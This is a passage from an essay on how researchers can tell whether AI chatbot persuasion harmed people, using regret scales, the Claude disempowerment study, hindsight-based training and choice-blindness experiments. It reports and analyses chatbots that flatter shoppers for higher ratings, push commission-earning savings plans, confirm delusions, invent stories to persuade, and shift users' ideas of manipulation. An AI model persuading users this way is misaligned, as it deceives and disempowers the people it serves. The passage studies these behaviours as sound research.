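| The choice did me a lot of harm | Strongly disagree (5) | 100 − 100 = 0 |
| The decision was a wise one | Neutral (3) | 50 |

The points add up to 150, so her score is 30. By a common convention, this is an important level of regret, even though she agrees that the decision was right and disagrees that she regrets it. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* explains that there is no standard cut-off, but researchers commonly treat any score above 0 as regret and a score above 25 as important regret. Someone who mildly approves of their choice on every statement scores exactly 25. Comparing groups' average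 scores is therefore safer than counting the people who "have regret".

Even without cut-offs, the scale measures regret about a decision, not about having been influenced. The smoker could strongly agree that quitting was right and wise, and so score 0, while still being furious about the lie. A patient who chose an operation without anyone's advice and now suffers from its complications could score 90. The statement about harm doesn't solve this problem, because it covers harm from the choice regardless of who or what led to that choice.

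*Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* reports that people with higher scores on the original scale tended to be less satisfied with their decision (correlations of −0.40 to −0.67), to be more conflicted about it (0.31 to 0.52) and to have a slightly lower quality of life (−0.25 to −0.30). These correlations support using the scale to detect unhappiness with a medical decision, but they don't show whether it would detect manipulation. The original validation also didn't measure whether people give the same answers when asked again later.

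To measure regret about influence, a researcher would have to add statements that mention the influencer, such as "I would have chosen differently without the chatbot", "I wish I had not relied on the chatbot", and "I object to how the chatbot tried to persuade me". The second is closest to process regret, and the third records resentment. The first is needed to connect the regret to the influence, but it is also the weakest, because the saver can only guess what she would have done.

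It would be better to ask these questions alongside the scale than to rewrite it. OHRI's *Decision Regret Scale* page, where researchers can get the scale, allows no changes except naming the specific condition or decision. Rewording can also change what a scale measures. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* lists an unvalidated version adapted for patients' relatives, with statements such as "I wish she would have chosen a different surgeon". This wish is about another person's choice and may involve no self-blame.

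Even with the original statements, people's answers aren't always consistent. Cronbach's alpha measures this consistency and is close to 1 when answers to the different items rise and fall together. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* cites values between 0.81 and 0.92 for the scale. But *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy* reports only 0.401 in its sample and advises caution about its results. Anyone using the scale with chatbot users would need to check its consistency again.

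### Regret in 1.5 million conversations

People sometimes tell a chatbot, without being asked, that they wish they hadn't listened to it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used such remarks as one sign of realised harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models classify the conversations and summarise common patterns.

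Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Most of their analysis concerns the potential for disempowerment, as when the assistant confirms a delusion or writes every message a user sends to a partner. If a conversation showed at least moderate potential, an AI judge looked for signs of actualized disempowerment, meaning that the harm had happened.

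An action counted only if there was concrete evidence that the user had done something specific because of the AI's influence, and that she regretted it, resented it, or recognised that it didn't reflect her own judgement or values. The instructions to the judge state that "Regret alone is insufficient." An action didn't count if the user had weighed the AI's advice and made her own choice, even if the choice turned out badly, or if she had followed the AI's technical advice and her code failed. The saver's action would count if she later wrote to the chatbot that it had made the risky plan sound so reasonable even though she had known better, but not if she wrote only that she was sorry to have lost money.

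The judge found realised distortion of actions in 0.018 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations sampled (about 270) and of beliefs in 0.048 per cent (about 720).

In summaries of about 50 cases about actions, users had sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that the AI had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". In summaries of about 50 cases about beliefs, users had come to accept conspiracy theories and other falsehoods, and appeared to act on them by ending relationships or confronting people. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret.

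The criteria explain part of this contrast. An action counted only if the user voiced regret or something close to it, but a false belief could count if the user declared herself convinced. There is probably also a real difference, because users can't regret a belief as false while they still hold it, and may even thank the chatbot for opening their eyes.

The judge found no cases of realised distortion of value judgements. A case counted only if the user had adopted a value from the AI and later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal. Gretchen, who came to like the salads her employer put on display, would not meet this test, and neither would someone whose values a chatbot had permanently changed. So finding no cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

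Users' ratings show a similar contrast between beliefs and actions. The researchers classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with signs of a realised false belief received a higher share of thumbs up than average, and those with signs of a regretted action received a much lower share. Users who choose to leave ratings may not be typical.

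Sharma and colleagues think their rates of realised harm are probably a lower bound. They analysed each conversation in isolation, so they could find only regret that a user voiced in the same conversation. This misses people who regret acting on the advice but never return, people who return but don't mention it, and people who never recognise what happened. Research on dissatisfied customers gives some support for this, since those who felt regret tended to change companies and to talk less about the experience. People who regret following a chatbot's advice may therefore be especially unlikely to tell it so.

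Mistakes by the judge could instead make the rates too high. The researchers' analysis of action distortion covered 13,172 conversations with at least moderate potential for it, and the judge marked about 270 of them, roughly 2 per cent, as realised. If it had wrongly marked 1 in 100 of the conversations as realised, about half of those cases would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. But unreported regret is probably a much larger problem than false alarms, because most people have no reason to return to tell a chatbot how its advice worked out.

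### Ratings given after the consequences

Researchers can show people what followed from their choice and then ask whether they regret it, instead of waiting for them to volunteer their regret. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLHS* to train better chatbots. In ordinary training on human feedback, people rate a conversation before they know how its advice will turn out, so a chatbot can get a better rating by making them too optimistic.

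Liang and colleagues describe the difference formally. In a simplified version, let U(s) be how good an outcome s would be for the person. Then

value in foresight = Σ b(s) U(s),

value in hindsight = Σ p(s) U(s),

where b(s) is the probability the person gives to s after talking to the chatbot, and p(s) is the probability of s according to a simulation that leaves the conversation out. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a suitable set is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. The chatbot falsely tells her that a cheap set has 8K, and she becomes 95 per cent sure of it. Her value in foresight is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the simulation puts the probability at 5 per cent, the value in hindsight is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9. The lie raised b but couldn't change p, so training on hindsight gives the chatbot no reward for it.

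In their method, a language model simulates the customer's decision and its consequences, and the rater judges the conversation only after seeing the result. During training, the raters were also language models. The researchers scored the customer's true utility as 0 if she bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked the feature she needed, and otherwise as the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. In one of the simulated shopping tests, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility was −0.71. For the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18.

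Liang and colleagues then tested two such chatbots on 200 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant received a shopping task with a fixed requirement, questioned one of the chatbots about three products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the researchers their measure of regret. The averages were:

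| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People were almost equally pleased with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought. Among those who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, early satisfaction did not correlate significantly with true utility. This is good evidence that later judgements can reveal a large difference in outcomes that early satisfaction does not.

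The regret in this experiment is mostly option regret. Participants discovered that a product was unsuitable, but the described procedure didn't include telling them how the developers had trained the chatbot, so returning the product doesn't show what they thought of its methods. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, participants learned about the chatbot's incentive but not what its advice would have led to. The shopping task also had a fixed requirement, like the scenarios Sabour and colleagues used, whereas the saver's choice has none.

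Liang and colleagues describe a simulated customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with limited hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and she chose it. If she then learned that its racks did adjust but not that the cheaper model's did too, she would have no reason for regret, although she had paid $180 more than necessary. Similarly, a saver who learns only how her own plan performed can't tell whether the other plan would have suited her better. The researchers also tested training in which the rater had full hindsight.

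How far ahead the rater can see matters too. Liang and colleagues prove that a simulation's estimate of which chatbot is better for someone gets closer to the truth as the simulation covers more time, because later consequences count for less and less. For savings, the simulation may need to cover many years. If the saver gives each year 95 per cent of the weight of the year before, judging the plan by this year and the next leaves out 0.95², or about 90 per cent, of the total weight.

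Their proof also assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed. Hindsight training removes a chatbot's reason to mislead people about outcomes, but it wouldn't remove the incentive in Bob's case, where the AI system gained by changing what he wanted.

Sharma and colleagues studied the incentives in more ordinary training by testing a preference model, which predicts the replies people would prefer so that developers can train an assistant towards them. They used 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, such as telling a user what to do when she ought to decide for herself. Selecting the replies that the model scored highest did not change the share of disempowering ones much. They suggest studying remedies such as training on people's long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users periodically. A check-in some months after the saver bought her plan could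 record regret she would otherwise never have reported.

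## When after-the-fact answers mislead

Asking the saver again after some months would catch more regret, but more answers help only if a researcher can draw a conclusion about harm from them. That inference needs premises, which researchers rarely state.

### Two inferences and four cases

If the saver approves of the risky plan, the inference from endorsement goes like this:

1. After the debriefing, she says that she endorses the change.
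2. She means it.
3. She knows what changed and how, and her approval doesn't rest on a false belief.
4. She judges by standards of her own, which the chatbot didn't give her.
5. If someone sincerely approves of a change, with true beliefs and by her own standards, it hasn't harmed her.
6. So the chatbot didn't harm her.

If she wishes she had kept to the steady plan, the inference from regret goes like this:

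1. After the debriefing, she says that she regrets the change.
2. She means it.
3. She regrets something the chatbot caused, and not bad luck or the mere fact that someone tricked her.
4. She judges the choice fairly, by what she could have known when she made it.
5. If someone sincerely rejects a change on those grounds, it has harmed her.
6. So the chatbot harmed her.

The fifth premise in each list is a version of the "as judged by themselves" standard, and Sunstein, who treats people's judgements as evidence, would add "probably" to it. Mary, who would have been glad of whichever insurance plan she got, already shows how the premise about a person's own standards can fail. The other premises can fail too, and then the answer and the harm come apart:

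| | Endorses the change | Regrets the change |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed | A supplement seller's chatbot persuades a man to replace his blood pressure tablets with garlic capsules. He feels fine and would do it again. | A shopping assistant sells a woman a warranty that duplicates cover she already has. She finds out and wants her money back. |
| Unharmed | A university's chatbot, with instructions to fill empty places, steers a student towards statistics. The course suits her and she is glad. | An insurer's chatbot talks a traveller into a fairly priced policy. Nothing goes wrong on the trip and he wishes he had kept the money. |

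An outsider can sort most of these cases without the user's verdict, because a cuff can measure blood pressure and anyone can compare two warranties. Nobody can do that for the saver, so it matters how often people endorse a harmful change or regret a harmless one (the top left and bottom right cells). Suppose a chatbot harmed 40 of 100 users, and 20 of those 40 endorse the change anyway, as do 48 of the other 60. Then the chatbot harmed 20 of the 68 who endorse the change (29 per cent) and 20 of the 32 who regret it (about 63 per cent). The answers are informative, but a researcher who took each one at face value would misjudge 32 of the 100 users, made up of the 20 who were harmed but endorse the change and the 12 who were not harmed but regret it.

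### Defending choices one never made

Psychologists at Lund University tested whether people who can explain why they approve of a choice know what they are approving of. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times with each person, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

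Participants noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including trials where they showed any sign of suspicion later, the figure was at most 26 per cent. In the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and raters found these explanations as emotional, specific and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people praised a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn face. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

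Few people have much at stake in judging a stranger's face, so the later work on opinions is closer to studies of AI influence. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, reversed two of each participant's answers to a survey of moral questions, and 69 per cent of participants missed at least one reversal. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, applied the method to the 2010 Swedish election. Participants said how they meant to vote and rated twelve policies that divided the left and right coalitions. While they wrote, the experimenter filled in a second sheet that favoured the other side, then stuck it over theirs.

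The 113 people who got altered sheets corrected only 22 per cent of the changed answers they had to justify, and 92 per cent of them accepted as their own a total score that conflicted with how they had meant to vote. Their voting intention then moved an average of 15.9 points towards the false score on a 100-point scale, and one in ten switched from one coalition to the other. In a control group of 47, voting intention moved an average of 1.7 points towards the true score.

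People who accept altered answers as their own don't always change their vote. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) repeated the trick in Buenos Aires a week before a presidential run-off. The 56 passers-by missed 60 per cent of the alterations they had to justify, yet none changed their vote. In an online version, 5 per cent changed their voting intention after false feedback and 3.9 per cent did so without it, a difference that chance could explain. Some passers-by had feelings about the other party that ruled out voting for it, whatever their score. People in the online version also expressed less confidence in altered answers than in genuine ones, even when they let the alteration stand, so they may have partly noticed the change.

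Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested how long such a change lasts. They moved two of each participant's answers across the midline of the scale, and the 140 participants let about half of these alterations pass. A week later, 41 per cent of the altered answers they had let pass were still across the midline from where they began, compared with 12 per cent of unaltered answers. That comparison overstates the effect, because people tended to let alterations pass on issues where they were less sure, and unsure opinions may drift anyway. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers, noticed or not, with the unaltered ones, because the answers to alter were picked at random. The altered answers had shifted 12.8 points further than the unaltered ones after a few minutes, and about 4.6 points further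 after a week. People who had to argue for an altered answer moved more than people who only read it out.

The closest study to the saver's case is McLaughlin and Somerville's (2013) *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, in which people in Ireland built five hypothetical pension portfolios of three to six funds each. Twice, the experimenters replaced one fund in the portfolio they displayed, first with a similar fund and then with a much riskier or safer one. Participants caught at most 37.2 per cent of the swaps. But of the responses people gave after missing a swap, 62 per cent still reflected their original preferences, and only 20 per cent implied a significant change. People who missed a swap therefore often did not adopt the swapped choice as their own.

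The effect also appears when people judge AI output. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses, then sometimes presented the rejected response as their choice and asked them to justify it. They objected to 9 per cent of 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the rejected response, which confused Lucifer with a planet, praised it as specific and accurate.

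### Blind, or just polite?

People may notice a swap without mentioning it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer version of the task in which 41 people chose between photographs and were shown the wrong one in eight of thirty trials. They reported 56 per cent of the swaps during the task. After a debriefing, they picked out 84 per cent from a sheet of all the pairs, with very few false alarms. Their pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't reported, much as they did at the ones they had. Ten people reported no swaps during the task, and nine of them explained that they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

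The swaps were easier to detect than a magician's sleight of hand, because each picture stayed on the screen for five seconds and they came often. The result shows that the usual measure overstates blindness, but not that the Swedish voters knew what was happening. Wu thinks the difference between missing a swap and keeping quiet about it doesn't matter for training AI models on people's preferences, because a wrong label does the same damage either way. It matters a lot for a study of harm, because someone who kept quiet still knows what she wanted.

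The saver's situation also differs from all of these experiments. Nobody is misleading her about which plan she chose, and the debriefing gives her information instead of withholding it as the card trick did. Strandberg and colleagues debriefed people only after the last measurement, so their experiment doesn't test what participants would endorse once they knew about the trick.

Because of choice blindness, people can fluently justify a choice they never made, so even a fluent answer from her still wouldn't show that her endorsement is genuine. Asking for a justification may also strengthen the opinion. Before participants in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* learned of the chatbot's incentive, they wrote about whether and why their opinion had changed, which could have made some of them more committed to the new view.

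Memory is a further problem, because people can't endorse a change without knowing what they thought before. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people later tried to recall their original answers. They misremembered 68 per cent of the altered answers they had accepted, in the direction of the alteration, and 19 per cent of the unaltered ones. A saver who now believes she always leaned towards the risky plan will approve of her current view without knowing that it changed.

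### Justifying the choice one did make

People may also talk themselves into liking what they actually chose. In Jack Brehm's classic 1956 experiment, women rated household appliances, chose one of two to take home, and rated everything again. They rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists took this as evidence of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, which people reduce by deciding that what they gave up wasn't so good. On this account, the saver's endorsement could be a way of easing her discomfort about a decision she has already made.

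Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the same pattern would appear even if choosing did not change anyone's preferences. For example, 100 people might each rate a toaster and a kettle 5 out of 10. These ratings are rough. Accurate ratings would be 6 for the toaster and 4 for the kettle from half of the people, and the reverse from the other half. Each person then takes home the item they prefer. If the second round of ratings is accurate, everyone gives 6 to the chosen item and 4 to the rejected one. The gap grows from 0 to 2 although nobody's taste has changed, because the choice revealed a preference that the first ratings had missed.

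Chen and Risen then asked some people to rank the options twice before choosing. The option they later chose still rose in the second ranking, before any choice could have raised it. This undermines the classic evidence but doesn't show that self-justification never happens. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 experiments designed to avoid the flaw and still found a moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

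The criticism partly restores the case for using endorsement as evidence in AI studies. If savers who picked the risky plan after talking to the chatbot like it more than they did beforehand, some may be justifying their choice, but others may have wanted the plan all along and rated it carelessly the first time.

### Beliefs that outlive the debriefing

The inference from endorsement also requires the saver's approval to rest on true beliefs. Debriefing is meant to ensure this, but it doesn't always work. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), students tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. Some were told they had got 24 of 25 pairs right, others 10. The researchers had set the scores in advance and later explained this to everyone. Students who had been told the high score still rated their ability higher than those who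 had been told the low one.

A common explanation is that the students had already thought of reasons for their scores, such as being good at reading other people's feelings, and still believed those reasons after learning the scores were false. In a second experiment, the effect largely disappeared for the students who had done the task when the debriefing also described how such beliefs persist. McFarland, Cheam and Buehler (2007) found that telling people the test itself was worthless, not just that their score was false, also helped.

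In more recent tests, false claims have less influence after correction. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 experiments with 6,527 participants. On average, a false claim still had a slight influence after it was corrected, a correlation of about 0.05. Corrections worked less well when people had encountered the claim repeatedly, when time had passed, or when its source seemed credible. They worked better when they came from that source.

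A long conversation with a trusted chatbot has several of the features that make correction harder. Suppose the chatbot told the saver that markets always recover within five years. The debriefing tells her about the commission, and she passes a quiz on it. Unless the debriefing also corrects the claim about markets, she may go on believing it and endorse the plan because of it, much as many of the Claude users in the study by Sharma and colleagues went on believing falsehoods that the assistant had confirmed. The laboratory evidence suggests that an explicit correction would usually undo most of the false claim's effect, but it is less informative about a belief that someone has spent an hour elaborating in her own words.

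### Regret without harm

The traveller with the unused insurance policy regrets a purchase that was sensible when he made it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told students about a doctor who decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, using a procedure that kills 8 per cent of patients. Students who read that the man lived rated the doctor's thinking more highly than students who read that he died, though the doctor had the same information either way. Students also rated a choice between gambles more highly when the rejected option turned out badly. When asked, they agreed that outcomes shouldn't count.

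These students were judging other people, and self-blame may make the effect stronger or weaker. But the saver's plan is also a gamble. If 100 savers took the risky plan on identical advice, it might double the money of 50 and halve the money of the other 50. If 60 per cent of the losers and 10 per cent of the winners regretted it, the study would record 35 cases of regret, 30 of them among the unlucky savers.

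One could fairly say that the chatbot left the losers poorer. But their losses also depend on the market, so they are an unreliable measure of what the chatbot did. A chatbot pushing the same plan in a rising market would look harmless. Liang and colleagues had less of this problem when they showed shoppers whether a product met their requirement, because the chatbot had misdescribed a fixed fact and luck had little effect on the result.

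Hindsight also distorts people's answers. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People who were told an ending judged it more likely than people who were told none, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. After a crash, the saver may feel that anyone could have seen it coming and that the chatbot therefore hid the obvious. After a boom, she may be just as sure that she always knew the plan was sound, so hindsight can produce endorsement as well as regret.

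People may also say they regret a good result because they are angry at being tricked. For example, an energy company's assistant might invent a neighbour's accident to get a woman to have her boiler checked, and the engineer might find a leak. When she learns that the neighbour never existed, she may tick "regret" because it is the only box that lets her object. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, participants rated the advice lower after learning of the hidden incentive. Resentment may explain part of that fall, but reasonable doubt about the advice would also lower the ratings, and we can't tell the two apart from the ratings alone.

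Participants also shape their answers to fit the study. A debriefing that announces manipulation encourages participants to report regret, but those in the choice blindness experiments tended to blame themselves for the researchers' trick. Whenever the voters tested by Hall and colleagues corrected an altered answer, they said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Only one of them suspected a trick. Grassi and colleagues asked 13 people who had reported some swaps why they had let others go, and 11 said they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Someone who blames herself for an experimenter's trick may also blame herself for a chatbot's, and report regret over her own carelessness. Another participant may endorse the change because she doesn't want to look gullible.

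### Changing what counts as manipulation

Asking about the means separately from the outcome was meant to catch the person who likes her plan but objects to how she came to it. This fails if the influence has changed what she finds objectionable. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) imagines an AI system that changes its users' views on what manipulation is, so that they come to see bypassing their reason, influencing them covertly and trying to get them to make mistakes as legitimate persuasion.

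The saver who didn't mind the commission because most salespeople earn one might be such a case. Perhaps she has thought so since her first job, or perhaps the chatbot has been telling her for months that every adviser is self-interested and that adults look after themselves. The debriefing can't reveal which is true, and it can't undo the chatbot's influence if the second is. She accepts every fact in it, passes the quiz, and still sees nothing wrong. The shift could also go the other way. If constant warnings taught people to see manipulation in any argument that moved them, they would regret ordinary persuasion.

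Klenk concludes that designers and regulators shouldn't simply revise their theory of manipulation to match what such users say, although he wants users' views to inform it. He favours a criterion that doesn't depend on their verdict. An influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the influencer didn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the person. The company's instructions to the savings chatbot would be good evidence of this, whatever the saver thinks. He admits that aims are hard to observe and that the criterion needs more work before anyone can apply it reliably. The criterion also doesn't settle when a person has changed her mind about manipulation for good reasons, as a reader of philosophy might.

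### What the person knows and what experts get wrong

Despite these problems, an outside judge isn't better by default. The saver knows how much she would mind a bad year, what the money is for, and whether she was already thinking of taking more risk before she used the chatbot. An observer would have to ask her for these facts. Even the man with the garlic capsules may have something to add. If his tablets made him so dizzy that he was about to stop taking them anyway, the chatbot did him less harm than his chart suggests. Only he can report the dizziness, though a doctor can judge his blood pressure better.

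Experts share some of the biases that distort regret. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthesiologists whether the care in 21 cases had been appropriate. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. A panel of financial advisers reviewing the saver's conversation after a crash could make the same mistake.

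Using an AI system as the judge doesn't obviously help either. Wu tested fifteen language models on the same kind of comparison that the 50 people had made, and calmly told them that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of the fifteen almost always objected. But when the experimenter explicitly pressed thirteen models to drop a choice they had made, the median model gave way in 91.4 per cent of trials. Several of these models are now old, and newer ones may hold out better. Studies of AI influence that use a model as judge rarely pressure it this way, so the result is more relevant to a judge that a user or researcher can argue with than to one reading a finished transcript.

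## Comparing answers with what would have happened otherwise

Expert panels and AI judges also make mistakes, so it is worth learning more from the saver's own answers. Her answer alone can't show that the chatbot harmed her, because nobody knows what she would have said without it. But a researcher can randomly assign some people to talk to the chatbot and others not to, then compare the two groups' answers. Many of the errors that distort one person's answer affect both groups alike, so the comparison removes them.

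A researcher needs this comparison because some people regret whatever they choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each picked one from a large catalogue, some using a search page and others a chatbot. They could then keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 61 and 70 per cent took the dollar, depending on the condition. People who had used the search page gave up their books about as often as those who had used a chatbot, and chance could explain the differences between conditions. Without the search-page group, a researcher might have concluded that the chatbots had talked most people into books they didn't want.

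### Excess regret

Excess regret is the regret rate in the influenced group minus the rate in the control group. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 200 savers to the chatbot that works for a commission and 200 to one that gives neutral advice. After everyone chooses a plan, she debriefs both groups with the same facts about the plans and also tells the first group about the commission. She then asks everyone whether they regret their choice.

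| | Influenced arm | Control arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the risky plan | 120 (60%) | 60 (30%) | 30 points |
| Regret their choice after debriefing | 50 (25%) | 20 (10%) | 15 points |

The raw regret rate of 25 per cent overstates the chatbot's effect, because 10 per cent of savers regret their choice even after neutral advice. Excess regret is 15 points. Since the chatbot moved 30 points' worth of savers to the risky plan, the researcher can divide one difference by the other:

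0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5.

The chatbot moved 60 savers and added 30 regrets, so about half of those it moved regret choosing the risky plan. Strictly, 30 is the rise in regret among them, and a few would have regretted the steady plan had they chosen it. If 6 would have, then 36 of the 60 now regret the risky one.

The groups are also small, so the estimates are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for excess regret runs from about 8 to 22 points, and the share of moved savers who regret it could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters.

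### What the division assumes

The division works only if the chatbot moves people in one direction. Suppose instead that it persuades 80 savers who would have taken the steady plan to take the risky one, but dissuades 20 who would have taken the risky plan. The risky plan still ends up with 60 − 20 + 80 = 120 takers, but the chatbot has changed 100 people's choices, so the 30 extra regrets amount to 30 per cent of the people moved. If it had moved 40 people each way, both arms would have chosen the risky plan equally often, and the researcher would conclude that the chatbot had moved nobody, although 80 savers had ended up with a different plan.

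The division also assumes that the chatbot changes regret only among the people it moved. The 60 savers who would have taken the risky plan anyway also talked to the chatbot and learned about the commission. If 15 of them report regret because they resent the trick, only 15 of the 30 extra regrets come from people the chatbot moved, and the true share is a quarter. The error can also go the other way, because hearing the risky plan praised for half an hour may leave those 60 savers happier with it than neutral advice would have. If that spares 6 of them their regret, the people the chatbot moved must account for 36 extra regrets, or 60 per cent of that group.

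A researcher can look for signs of this problem among the 80 influenced savers who took the steady plan. If the chatbot pushes people only towards risk, it didn't change any of their choices. Suppose 20 of them (25%) report regret, compared with 14 of the 140 controls (10%) who made the same choice. Then something other than a changed choice is probably causing regret, although the groups aren't strictly comparable, because the 140 include people the chatbot would have persuaded to choose differently.

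Measuring excess regret requires neither assumption. Random assignment is enough to show that 15 more savers in every 100 regret their choice than would have after neutral advice. But this difference is the combined effect of the conversation and the news about the commission, and it doesn't show which savers' choices the chatbot changed.

### Offering to undo the choice

When saying "I regret it" has no consequences, people may say it to please the researcher, or deny it to avoid looking gullible. A reversal offer gives the answer consequences by letting people actually undo, after debriefing, the choice they made under influence. The researcher might offer to move the saver's money to the steady plan without a fee, on the terms she would have got on the first day. Without those terms, savers whose plan had just lost money would get a worse offer than the others.

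The e-book experiment came close to this, because participants chose between the book and the dollar again after the debriefing. Among people who had used the search page, the share keeping the book fell by 1.2 percentage points, which chance could explain. Among people whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, it fell by about 5 points.

The persuasive chatbot led 61.2 per cent of people to a sponsored book, against 22.4 per cent with the search page, so it moved about 39 in every 100 people. The extra reversals come to just under 4 in every 100, or about a tenth of that by the same rough division. This is weaker evidence that people stood by their choices than it looks. About two thirds had already given up their books before the debriefing, so only the remaining third could show a change of mind by taking the dollar, and roughly one in seven of them did. The researchers had also picked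 the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot wasn't steering people towards worse books on average, as a company pushing its most profitable product might.

The terms of the offer also affect the result. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when it was $2, which would have left hardly anyone whose later reversal the researchers could observe, so they settled on $1. A reversal rate reported without the terms of the offer is therefore incomplete.

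One group had known from the start that the chatbot would promote some books, and had seen "Sponsored" labels on them. Its keep rate fell by 5 points too. These participants can hardly have been reacting to learning that the chatbot promoted books, though many hadn't noticed which ones it favoured. Their reversals may partly reflect annoyance, which the researchers think explains the drop in general. So offering people a reversal doesn't separate dislike of the plan from dislike of the method any better than asking them a question does.

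Inertia is another difficulty, since a saver may want the steady plan but, like Edna, never return the form. The researcher can avoid this by asking everyone in both arms to choose a plan afresh, so that keeping the old plan takes as much effort as changing it. Some actions can't be undone at all, such as sending a message to a former partner on a chatbot's advice, so the researcher can't offer to reverse them.

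### Asking again later

An answer given minutes after the debriefing may reflect the shock of the news or the chatbot's still-fresh arguments, and either effect may fade or last. In the experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, the altered survey answers still affected people's attitudes a week later, though less than at first. Researchers can find out whether regret or endorsement lasts by asking both arms the same questions again weeks or months later.

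Some participants won't reply, and those who regret their choice may be the least willing to discuss it. In the worked example, suppose 60 per cent of the savers with regrets reply, and 80 per cent of the others. In the influenced arm, the researcher hears from 30 savers with regrets and 120 without, a regret rate of 20 per cent. In the control arm she hears from 12 and 144, a rate of about 8 per cent. She therefore measures excess regret of about 12 points, but would have measured 15 if everyone had replied.

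Regret at follow-up also depends on how the plans have performed. If markets have fallen by then, savers with the risky plan will regret it more, and the influenced arm contains twice as many of them. Random assignment doesn't remove this effect, because the chatbot led the extra savers to choose that plan. Whether the chatbot advised them badly depends on how the plan looked on the day they chose it. Recruiting savers over several months would help, since their plans would then go through different market conditions. So would an early follow-up, before the plans have gained or lost much.

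### Pushing people both ways

Comparing the influenced savers with controls doesn't detect the problem in Mary's insurance example, where a person would be happy with whatever she got. If the chatbot makes people like the risky plan, excess regret could be zero. The researcher can test for this by adding an arm in which the chatbot pushes the steady plan just as hard.

Suppose 120 of the 200 savers pushed towards risk choose the risky plan, compared with 50 of the 200 pushed towards safety. After the debriefing, 90 per cent of each arm say they endorse their choice. The researcher then asks everyone to choose again, and 100 savers in the first arm and 60 in the second pick the risky plan. The gap between the arms has shrunk from 35 percentage points to 20. The remaining gap reflects approval that depends on which way the chatbot pushed, since the arms were alike to begin with. If the gap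 had almost closed, the debriefing would have undone most of the influence, and the remaining endorsements would be much better evidence.

This design can't show who would have approved of whichever plan they were pushed towards, because each person is pushed only once. It also needs more participants and steers some people towards an option that may be worse for them. That is defensible when both options are reasonable, as with the two savings plans, but the design shouldn't be used to compare blood pressure tablets with garlic capsules. Akbulut and colleagues had already pushed people in opposite directions in their finance task, so they would have needed only the extra questions.

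### Showing people the neutral advice

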